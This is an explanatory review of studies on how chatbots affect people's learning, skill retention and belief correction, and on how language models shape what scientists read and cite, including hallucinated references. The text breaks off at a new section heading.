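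According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, the researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and software that analysed the text. In one experiment, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found the chatbot-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy. These are reasonable measures of how well people can pass on what they have just read. But participants wrote their advice straight afterwards, so the results are little guide to what they would remember a month later.

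Time may explain part of the gap, because people with summaries stopped sooner. Their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice, so they had little reason to keep reading. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment with a similar trade-off, in which people who researched with ChatGPT reported less mental strain but engaged in less depth than people who used a search engine.

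### Practising with the answer at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their books and notes, while others also had one of two chatbots. GPT Base was much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without the answer, and teachers had given it the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes.

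In practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no chatbot, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of about 0.2 SD. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, so the tutor did not measurably improve what pupils could do without it.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils with GPT Base learned less mainly because they used it as a crutch. Its mistakes were another possible cause, as it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. But its logical errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problem. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

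Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among adults. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the full solution. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 SD). The assisted group wasn't significantly faster, though four of the 26 unassisted programmers ran out of time on the second task. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the unassisted programmers had encountered and fixed more errors themselves. The research was done at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

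Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the assisted programmers and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
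| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or better programmers, to begin with.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. However, the researchers had excluded people who got few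 of the first 12 right. This removed weak participants from the control group, but in the AI group the chatbot helped such people get enough right to stay in. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a short test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.2 SD. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but this could be chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that they do worse.

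In the repeat, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. They had worked without help, like the control group, so they must have been more able or more determined, though the test beforehand had not shown it. Differences in ability or determination could also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

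### Trials in which students gained

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some could use ChatGPT alongside the web, while the others had only the web and the library. All then took a multiple-choice test unaided. Students without ChatGPT got 56.3% right, and those with it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher.

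A week later, the students took a second, unannounced test. The ChatGPT group still scored higher, by 3.9 points (0.21 SD), and wrote better essays without help, by 0.24 SD. Both differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students in the ChatGPT group admitted to breaking the rules during the first test, and without them the immediate gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, so the gain a week later, though smaller than the immediate gain with all students included, may be more trustworthy.

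This seems to contradict Melumad and Yun, but their participants could stop whenever they felt they had enough information. Most of the Middlebury students used the full 35 minutes with or without ChatGPT, and those who had it spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. A chatbot may therefore help people learn more per minute but still leave them knowing less if they use the time it saves for something else.

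*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found gains. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 students had 25 minutes to study an economics textbook extract for a test immediately afterwards. Some had an AI tutor that drew on the course material. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who had it from the start gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD. The difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.066), but the researchers had expected the students who waited to do best. Those students sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, which seems to have interrupted their reading.

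Surprisingly, unrestricted access helped in Berlin although it did harm in Turkey. I think the task explains much of this. The Turkish pupils had exercises to complete, so they could copy the answers. The Berlin students had no exercise or essay to hand in and could only ask the tutor about the text.

Results from longer courses are encouraging but harder to interpret. Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a trial in which every student had the same AI tutor, but for some of them the software also tailored the order of practice problems. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam. The trial shows the value of tailoring the order of problems, but not whether students with the tutor learned more than students without one. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports on Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors during online lessons.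 With it, 66% of pupils passed their lesson tests, compared with 62% without it, but end-of-year exam results did not improve.

### What the pooled results show

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 11 results from ten studies of programming courses. Its average gain is 0.14 SD, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so a modest loss is possible. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* finds an average knowledge gain of 0.53 SD from language models used as personal learning aids, across 12 trials with 955 students, but rates the certainty of this finding as very low.

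The same review gives a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new trial would probably fall. It runs from −0.81 to 1.88 SD, or from serious harm to enormous benefit, so the average is a poor guide for a teacher to what will happen in a particular class. Some of the variation may arise because the programming studies differ in whether students could still use AI during the tests. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that found broadly positive, moderate to large effects on achievement, but notes that no studies of long-term effects exist yet.

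### Weeks and months later

*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) is a randomised experiment that followed undergraduates for seven weeks. The students attempted problems with an adaptive AI system before being taught the material, then were randomly assigned to different ways of revising. Two groups used spaced retrieval practice, repeatedly trying to recall the material at intervals. Both outperformed the students who used AI to study however they liked. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show what AI added, but it suggests that students left to direct their own AI study don't choose the most effective methods.

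*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online maths tutor, which cover a longer period. It separates problems that a chatbot can easily solve from those it can't. After chatbots arrived, unsupervised students got through the easily solved problems faster, but supervised students did not. In later supervised tests, students remembered less of the material they had rushed through. This is weaker evidence than a trial because nobody assigned the students to use AI. But a general decline in students' ability would have affected both kinds of problem, and the software picked some of the later questions at random, so the result can't be explained by weaker students getting harder questions.

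### The brain-recording study

The best-known study is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote essays. As *PAUSE* (2026) summarises the results, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worse at recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

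The lingering effects are the worrying part, but they have the least evidence behind them. Only 18 participants remained for the last session (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results, and how hard the work would be to reproduce.

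The other results are easier to believe but less alarming. People naturally remember less of a text they did not fully write, and lower brain activity is expected during an easier task and isn't evidence of damage. The trials in Turkey and at Anthropic are a better guide to whether people lose anything, because they tested skills directly in larger or more tightly controlled comparisons.

### Correcting false beliefs

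A chatbot can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence that addressed their own reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The main analyses included 2,044 believers. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. They also weakened belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't covered.

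In 2026, *Science* warned readers about problems with the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, which still showed a reduction of roughly 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Those experiments are stronger reassurance than the correction alone because they don't depend on the original data.

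Other experiments have varied the method or the topic. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the AI persuaded people even when they thought it was human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the finding to a centuries-old form of prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the approach on 789 Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when reliable information was still scarce.

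A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale of belief, so many participants probably still leaned towards their theory. The researchers also told the model which way to argue, and a model with different instructions might be just as persuasive in favour of a falsehood. In everyday use, believers would have to start the conversation themselves. Still, a lasting correction on a subject where people famously resist evidence is a gain in accuracy, and it has to be weighed against the losses in the Turkish classrooms.

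### Replacing effort or prompting it

Learning that a claim is false takes much less practice than learning to add fractions or debug a program. Someone who believes a false claim can mostly correct the belief by reading and understanding a good rebuttal, but a pupil who has read a worked solution still needs to practice solving problems. So a chatbot could correct beliefs well but teach skills badly.

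For skills, the results depend largely on whether the chatbot does the work or gets the learner to do it. Contractor and Reyes looked for experiments that randomly steered people towards different uses of the same AI tool, and found six. In four of them, steering people towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The methods included withholding answers, giving students written advice and requiring them to take notes. In the other two, a specially designed tutor did no better than ChatGPT, and written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions without improving their exam results. The gains are relative to another way of using AI. In the Turkish trial, one of the six, the better method only brought pupils level with those who had no AI.

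Contractor and Reyes explain the difference with a model in which a student cares about what she knows and how good her essay is, and divides her effort between research and writing. If she uses AI as a tutor, she learns more from each minute of research, so she does more of it. If AI writes the essay, its quality no longer depends on her, so she puts less effort into both activities and learns less. She lets AI write the essay if its version is good enough compared with her own, and the more she cares about knowing the subject, the better that version has to be.

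The Middlebury results fit the model but are not conclusive. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's. A week later, when they wrote without it, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. They also scored 0.24 SD lower than the control group on a test, while students who had used ChatGPT only as a tutor scored 0.24 SD higher. But only 9% of the students who used ChatGPT, perhaps seven people, used it only to write for them, and they may have been the least interested in the topic.

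The model also implies that progress in AI will both help and hurt learning, because a better chatbot is a better tutor but also makes students more tempted to have it write their essays. Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind today's best models, so they can't show which effect is stronger now. Convenience matters too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

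### What the trials cannot show

The control groups in recent trials include people who already use AI. More than 80% of Middlebury students used it, so the trial there shows what AI users learn during an hour without it. Students who have grown used to ChatGPT might be worse at studying without it than students who never had it. Some people in control groups also use AI when they are supposed to work without it, as 35% did in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies.

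Researchers also can't yet tell whether small losses add up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between two kinds of evidence. Experiments can test whether a person has gained a skill, but only in small groups over short periods. Companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only what they did with AI, not what they could do without it. Finished work doesn't show this either, because two competitive programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution when only one of them has practised (Yao, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026). If a person's effort also produces knowledge that others use, as one economic model assumes, the losses would reach beyond the people who skipped the effort.

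The largest gap in this research is how people choose what to learn. Every learning trial assigned people a topic, but outside a laboratory they choose for themselves. Over ten years, the questions Chloe asks may affect what she knows more than small differences in how much she remembers of each answer. A chatbot makes it easy to ask about things outside her field, so she might explore subjects she would never have looked up. It could also answer exactly what she asked about copper sprays, and she would never see the neighbouring page on planting dates.

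The little evidence on this is observational. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied people's web use and found that using language models was associated with more exploration by individuals and a shift in which parts of the web they paid attention to. Curious people may be quicker to take up chatbots, which would produce the same pattern. Even if chatbots do lead each person to explore more, they may lead everyone to the same places.

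## Do researchers cite and study different things?

The works that researchers cite are a partial record of where they looked. These citations are the best evidence on whether AI is changing what people explore, but they leave out a lot, as an experiment with Wikipedia showed some years before ChatGPT.

### How Wikipedia changed chemistry papers

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on topics from graduate chemistry courses that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015 they uploaded about half of the articles, chosen at random, and withheld the rest. The pages with the new material drew more than 4,400 views a month each.

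They then compared the wording of each article with that of papers in Elsevier's journals before and after the upload. The average similarity was only about 1.5%, since most chemistry papers have little to do with any one article. Over the following months, similarity to the articles that were not uploaded fell by 0.026 percentage points, while similarity to the uploaded ones rose slightly. The difference between the two changes was 0.033 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

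The figure is tiny because it averages over many irrelevant papers. Nearly all of the change came from the 4% of papers closest in subject, where the number of similar papers rose by about 7%. That works out at 41 Elsevier papers for each article. Elsevier has about 16% of the journal market, so Thompson and Hanley scale this up to roughly 250 papers that each article influenced to some extent. The calculation is rough, and the estimates changed between drafts. An earlier version put the effect at one in every 830 words of related papers. Thompson and Hanley also ran the experiment with 45 articles on econometrics, but these drew about a thirtieth as many readers, too few to show an effect either way.

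The effect was clearest in papers' introductions and about half as large in their methods sections. Chemists seem to have used Wikipedia more to describe their field than to design their experiments, though nine months may be too short for a change in experiments to reach print. Papers cited in the uploaded articles also gained citations.

Only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia, so reference lists alone would not show its influence on chemists. Chatbots may also influence papers without being cited.

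Other evidence is less striking. *A Map of Science in Wikipedia* (2021) describes a trial in which Adams and colleagues added evidence about schizophrenia treatments to Wikipedia pages. They found no significant change in how often people opened the full text, but altmetric scores, which track online attention, did change. A reference source can change how scientists write, but the size of the effect depends on the subject and what researchers measure.

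### Reading and citing after Bing Chat

The most encouraging evidence on chatbots comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints came from the archives arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

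They also had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, showing which website each visitor came from. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues used this as a natural experiment and compared the change in what visitors from Bing opened with the change for visitors from Google. After the launch, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate. The works they opened were also about two months (0.18 years) newer and had fewer citations.

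The records don't show who used the chatbot and who clicked an ordinary Bing link. If only some visitors used it, the effect on those people was probably larger than the average. But the launch may have attracted visitors who were already more interested in new work, which would exaggerate the effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues inferred which authors used language models from the wording of their abstracts. They compared abstracts from before 2023 with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, then looked for the same signs of rewriting in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper with these signs. Compared with similar authors who showed no signs, adopters went on to cite works that were 0.379 years (about four and a half months) newer and 2.34% less cited. Adopters were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, though this difference was not statistically significant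 on SSRN.

These results count against the fear that models send everyone to the same famous papers. But the effects are small, and the findings on age and citations overlap, since younger papers have had less time to collect citations. Kusumegi and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards more diverse knowledge, but they measured the age, popularity and format of the cited works, not their variety. If every blight researcher cited Ana's new paper instead of ten different old ones, their references would be younger and less cited, but also less varied.

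Another problem is that Kusumegi and colleagues' detection method catches researchers who have a model write the abstract but misses those who use one only to find papers, even though a model has most directly affected what the second group reads. It also can't tell which of several co-authors used the model. They say they haven't identified cause and effect. Someone moving into a new field might start using a chatbot and citing newer work at the same time, without either causing the other. The study's data also end in June 2024, before chatbots could carry out long literature searches on their own.

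Adopters also produced 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. This affects what other people read, because reviewers and editors have to choose among more submissions with less information to judge them by. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of language model use, but a worse chance in papers with them. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose will rely on the author's reputation instead, which would cancel some of the benefit to outsiders.

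### What models cite without an author

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models working alone and got nearly the opposite result. They took 1,746 papers from three leading 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. Six models each had to replace every missing sentence and cite as many real papers as the original had. The models could see the surrounding sentences, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. The original citations served as the baseline.

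Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or just mentioning it. Contrasting sentences made up 19% of those by the human authors and between 10.7% and 17.2% of those by each model. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting sentences than the authors did. In one case, the author had written that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and a sentence saying that models can show such abilities.

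The judge was a language model and could have misread other models' prose, so three people labelled a sample without seeing the judge's labels. By majority vote, contrasting sentences fell from 26% in the original papers to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract made little difference. But the original researchers knew which rival method they had set out to beat, while a model with a few lines of context can only guess. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a full draft gives it much more context.

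The models also tended to choose heavily cited papers. When supporting a claim, GPT-5.1 typically chose papers with 3.59 times as many citations as the authors' choices, and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose papers with 4.45 times as many. The gap was much smaller when the models expressed disagreement, and in those cases two of them chose papers with fewer citations than the authors' choices.

In contrasting sentences, the papers the models cited were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the authors cited. Some of this gap was inevitable, because the conference papers all appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not cite the newest competing papers. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024, and the age gap was still largest for contrasting citations. This supports their claim that the bias depends on the purpose of the citation, but it doesn't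 show how much of the overall gap would remain if the models had been trained on recent work.

In one respect, the models cited more widely than people did. Authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of the cases that Liu and colleagues could trace, while the models cited these people in at most 1.6%. This could reduce favouritism, though researchers in the same circle may also know the subject best. The comparison covers only about a quarter of the authors' citations, because many of the researchers did not appear in the network of co-authors.

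### Do models agree on what deserves a citation?

A model working from memory will tend to name papers mentioned often in its training data, so its preference for famous work might disappear if it had a good list to choose from. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They showed each of 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a random 30 of the papers at a time and asked for a short article citing no more than ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates and removed the citation counts.

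If a model chose at random, the 12 most-cited of the 120 papers would receive 15.6% of its citations. This is above 10% because some papers appear in more lists and some are chosen more often by chance. In the experiment, the top 12 received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each paper appeared in about 30 lists, and a paper with a one-in-three chance of selection each time would go uncited about five times in a million. Yet every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

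The models also favoured largely the same papers. A single shared ranking accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation in their preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company, so even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. A researcher who asks three chatbots which papers to cite may get much the same suggestions from each.

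Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the same lists to human experts, whose choices looked like random selection. The top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations, compared with 18.7% by chance and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models on the same lists. This evidence about experts is weaker than it seems, because one of the eight experts completed 41 of the 53 lists. The experts were also choosing papers for an exercise, whereas someone writing a real article needs certain papers for their argument.

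The experiment doesn't show that the models chose badly. They may have recognised better papers from their abstracts, in which case some concentration would be useful. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the shared ranking reflects a consensus the models absorbed in training or a common idea of what a citable paper sounds like. The experiment covered a single topic, and all the papers had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both the classics and the most obscure work. In trial runs without the limit of ten papers, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30, and their choices were indistinguishable from chance. The effect might therefore be much weaker in a long review article than in a short one.

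### References to papers that do not exist

In the test by Liu and colleagues, a publication database contained 86.7% of the works that human authors had cited, but only between 39.5% and 81.9% of those the models named. Most of the missing works the researchers checked were the models' mistakes. Of 100 missing works named by GPT-5.1, 28 were invented and 51 were real works with garbled titles. Of 100 named by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, 73 were invented and 24 had garbled titles.

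In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many hallucinated citations reach the scientific record. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the same three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles in medicine and biology. They searched for each title in two large databases and, if it was in neither, on Google Scholar.

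A reference can be untraceable without being hallucinated, because databases have gaps and authors have always made mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the rise in untraceable references above the rate before chatbots. This method estimates the total number of hallucinated references but can't identify which ones they are.

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
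|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The method isn't precise enough to support such an exact figure, but Zhao and colleagues think it is probably too low, because they counted only references whose titles don't exist and ignored small errors in spelling and format.

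The rates are low, but the invented references are spread thinly across many papers. An arXiv paper has about 30 references on average, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. The share of arXiv papers with some untraceable references, but no more than a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.1 points. Many of these papers may be sound in other respects, so readers can't avoid invented references just by skipping papers that are obviously bad.

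Language models are the most likely cause of the hallucinated references. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of model use had more of them, as did the fields where those signs were most common. Papers with hallucinated references also tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors (in many fields the senior ones) had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in annual output, so the people most likely to add fake references were also producing many more papers than before.

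When fake references name real researchers, those researchers tend to be prominent. They had published 68.8% more papers and had 58.3% higher citation impact than the researchers named in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in papers that also contained untraceable ones favoured more prominent authors too. The pattern in genuine references matters more for the spread of knowledge, because there are far more of them than fake ones and nobody would notice anything wrong with them.

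Existing checks remove only a small share of hallucinated references. Moderators at arXiv were more likely to reject papers that contained them, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of these references still got through. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

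Readers can't trace a claim to its evidence through a fake reference. Those who look it up will usually discover that it is fake and lose only some time. The risk increases as fakes spread from one reference list to another. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has indexed only from other papers' references, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Someone who checks a reference there may find an entry and wrongly conclude that the paper exists. Automated checkers could catch many invented titles, but they are much worse at catching real papers that don't support the claim. This audit did not count such cases.

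### Do scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics?

Hao and colleagues looked at what researchers chose to study, using 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them. A program identified 310,957 of the papers (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

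Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Much of this gap probably reflects which scientists choose to use AI. For a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had been equally productive until then and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year. In a similar comparison of scientists with matching early citations, the AI users were receiving 24.45% more citations a year by then. These advantages give each scientist a good reason to use AI, whatever its effect on the field.

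The finding about topics depends on a measure called knowledge extent. A program turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, whose 768 numbers mark a point in an abstract space. For a sample of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, the researchers find the centre and then the distance from it to the farthest paper:

c = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

KE = the largest of the distances ‖pᵢ − c‖

The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, calculated KE for both, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The abstract describes this as a 4.63% fall in the volume of topics studied, which is easy to misread as 4.63% fewer topics, but the method doesn't count topics.

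An example with points on a line shows the difference. Four papers at 0, 1, 2 and 9 have their centre at 3, and the farthest is 6 away, so KE is 6. Four papers at 1, 1, 1 and 9 also have their centre at 3 and a KE of 6, though they cover two topics instead of four. One outlying paper can decide the result, which is partly why the researchers averaged over so many samples. They also calculated the entropy of the distribution, which takes every paper into account, and it was lower for AI papers too. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

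Shared vocabulary may account for part of the difference. Two papers that both mention neural networks will probably get more similar embeddings than two that don't, even if one is about earthquakes and the other about proteins. The comparison is also between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. Science as a whole narrows only if AI work replaces work on other topics, which is plausible when AI work helps researchers' careers but is harder to show.

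Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. Topics whose papers mentioned data more often tended to have a larger share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the period up to 2014 and has been 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations and its funding made almost no difference to this share. They warn that questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, may be neglected.

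They also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. If n papers cite an original paper and there are k citations among them, engagement is 2k/(n(n − 1)), the share of possible links that exist. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without reading one another's work.

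Popularity might explain some of that gap, because engagement falls as n grows. If ten papers cite an original and each also cites one of the others on average, engagement is about 22%. If 20 papers do the same, it is about 11%, although each paper still cites one other on average. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, so unless the comparison holds n constant, it would show lower engagement for AI papers even if scientists behaved identically.

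These findings are mostly about AI tools other than chatbots. Most of the period the study covers came before chatbots, and the AI methods it found most often include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort or predict data and can't recommend papers. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got consistent, though preliminary, results. But they counted a paper as using AI only if its title or abstract suggested it, so if a biologist found half her references with ChatGPT and didn't mention it there, her paper would be in the comparison group.

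### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they examined different people, tools and years.

| Study | Who or what made the choices | Where the options came from | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues, on reading | People who reached arXiv through Bing | Web search, for some people with a chatbot | To June 2024 | More books, and newer and less-cited works |
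| Kusumegi and colleagues, on citing | Authors whose abstracts show signs of a model | Anything the authors used | To June 2024 | Newer and slightly less-cited works |
| Liu and colleagues | Models alone | Memory | Papers from 2025 | Older and more famous works, and less criticism |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Models alone | Lists of 30 real papers | Papers from 2015 to 2022 | Much the same favourites for every model |
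| Zhao and colleagues | Authors whose papers contain untraceable references | Anything the authors used | To August 2025 | More prominent researchers |
| Hao and colleagues | Scientists who use AI, mostly not chatbots | Not applicable | 1980 to 2025 | Topics closer together |

Authors don't accept every reference a model suggests. In the masked-citation test, about 20% to 60% of the models' citations matched no record, but hallucinations make up less than 2% of references in real papers. Many authors never ask a model for references, and others must be discarding the bad ones.

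This kind of filtering could explain how a model that favours famous papers might still broaden an author's reading. Suppose Ana plans to cite ten works on blight, eight of them famous. A chatbot suggests ten, nine of them famous. She already knows those nine and has either cited them or decided not to, so she adds only the tenth, which is new to her. Eight of her 11 citations are now famous works, or 73% instead of 80%.

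The same process could also make researchers' reference lists more alike, if a chatbot suggests the same obscure paper to everyone who asks about blight. The shared preferences that Alemohammad and colleagues found make this plausible. The average age and citation counts of cited papers don't measure this overlap, so the gains that Kusumegi and colleagues report could occur whether variety across a field rose or fell. To find out which happened, someone would have to compare how much different researchers' reference lists on the same topic overlapped before and after they began using models.

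**Memory and retrieval.** Bing Chat searched the web, which helps to explain why its users found recent work that a model could not have learned about in training. In the masked-citation test, the models had to rely on memory. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search the web for 599 of the missing sentences, it was no more likely to disagree. About 10% of its sentences were contrasting, compared with 33% of the original sentences in that sample. Liu and colleagues checked only the tone, so it is unclear whether searching would have led the model to newer or less famous papers. Search can offer more papers to choose from, but Alemohammad and colleagues' results suggest that models would still choose much the same ones.

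**Papers and their authors.** Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters of language models cite papers that are less famous, while Zhao and colleagues found that papers with untraceable references cite people who are more famous. Four researchers worked on both studies, so a difference in approach is an unlikely explanation. Both findings may be right, because a prominent scientist's newest paper has had little time to collect citations. Another possibility is that authors who let fake references through are less careful than other chatbot users and accept more of the famous names a model suggests.

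An author can read a paper without citing it, or cite it without reading it. A person who follows a link from Bing to a book has at least opened it, whereas a model may add a reference that nobody opens. ArXiv visits are therefore better evidence of what people learn, and citations are better evidence of who gets credit. Neither shows whether published papers have become less critical of earlier work. The masked-citation test doesn't show this either, because it measured what models would write, not what authors publish.

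Hallucinated references rose most steeply from the middle of 2024, just as Kusumegi and colleagues' data ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots began searching the web and compiling reference lists with less human involvement at that time. If so, the research that found broader reading covers a period when most researchers still looked up papers themselves and used models mainly to polish their prose. In the masked-citation test, even GPT-5.1 had to work mostly from memory. No study here follows researchers who hand the whole literature search to an AI agent, which many can now do.

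## Does what people treat as common knowledge change?

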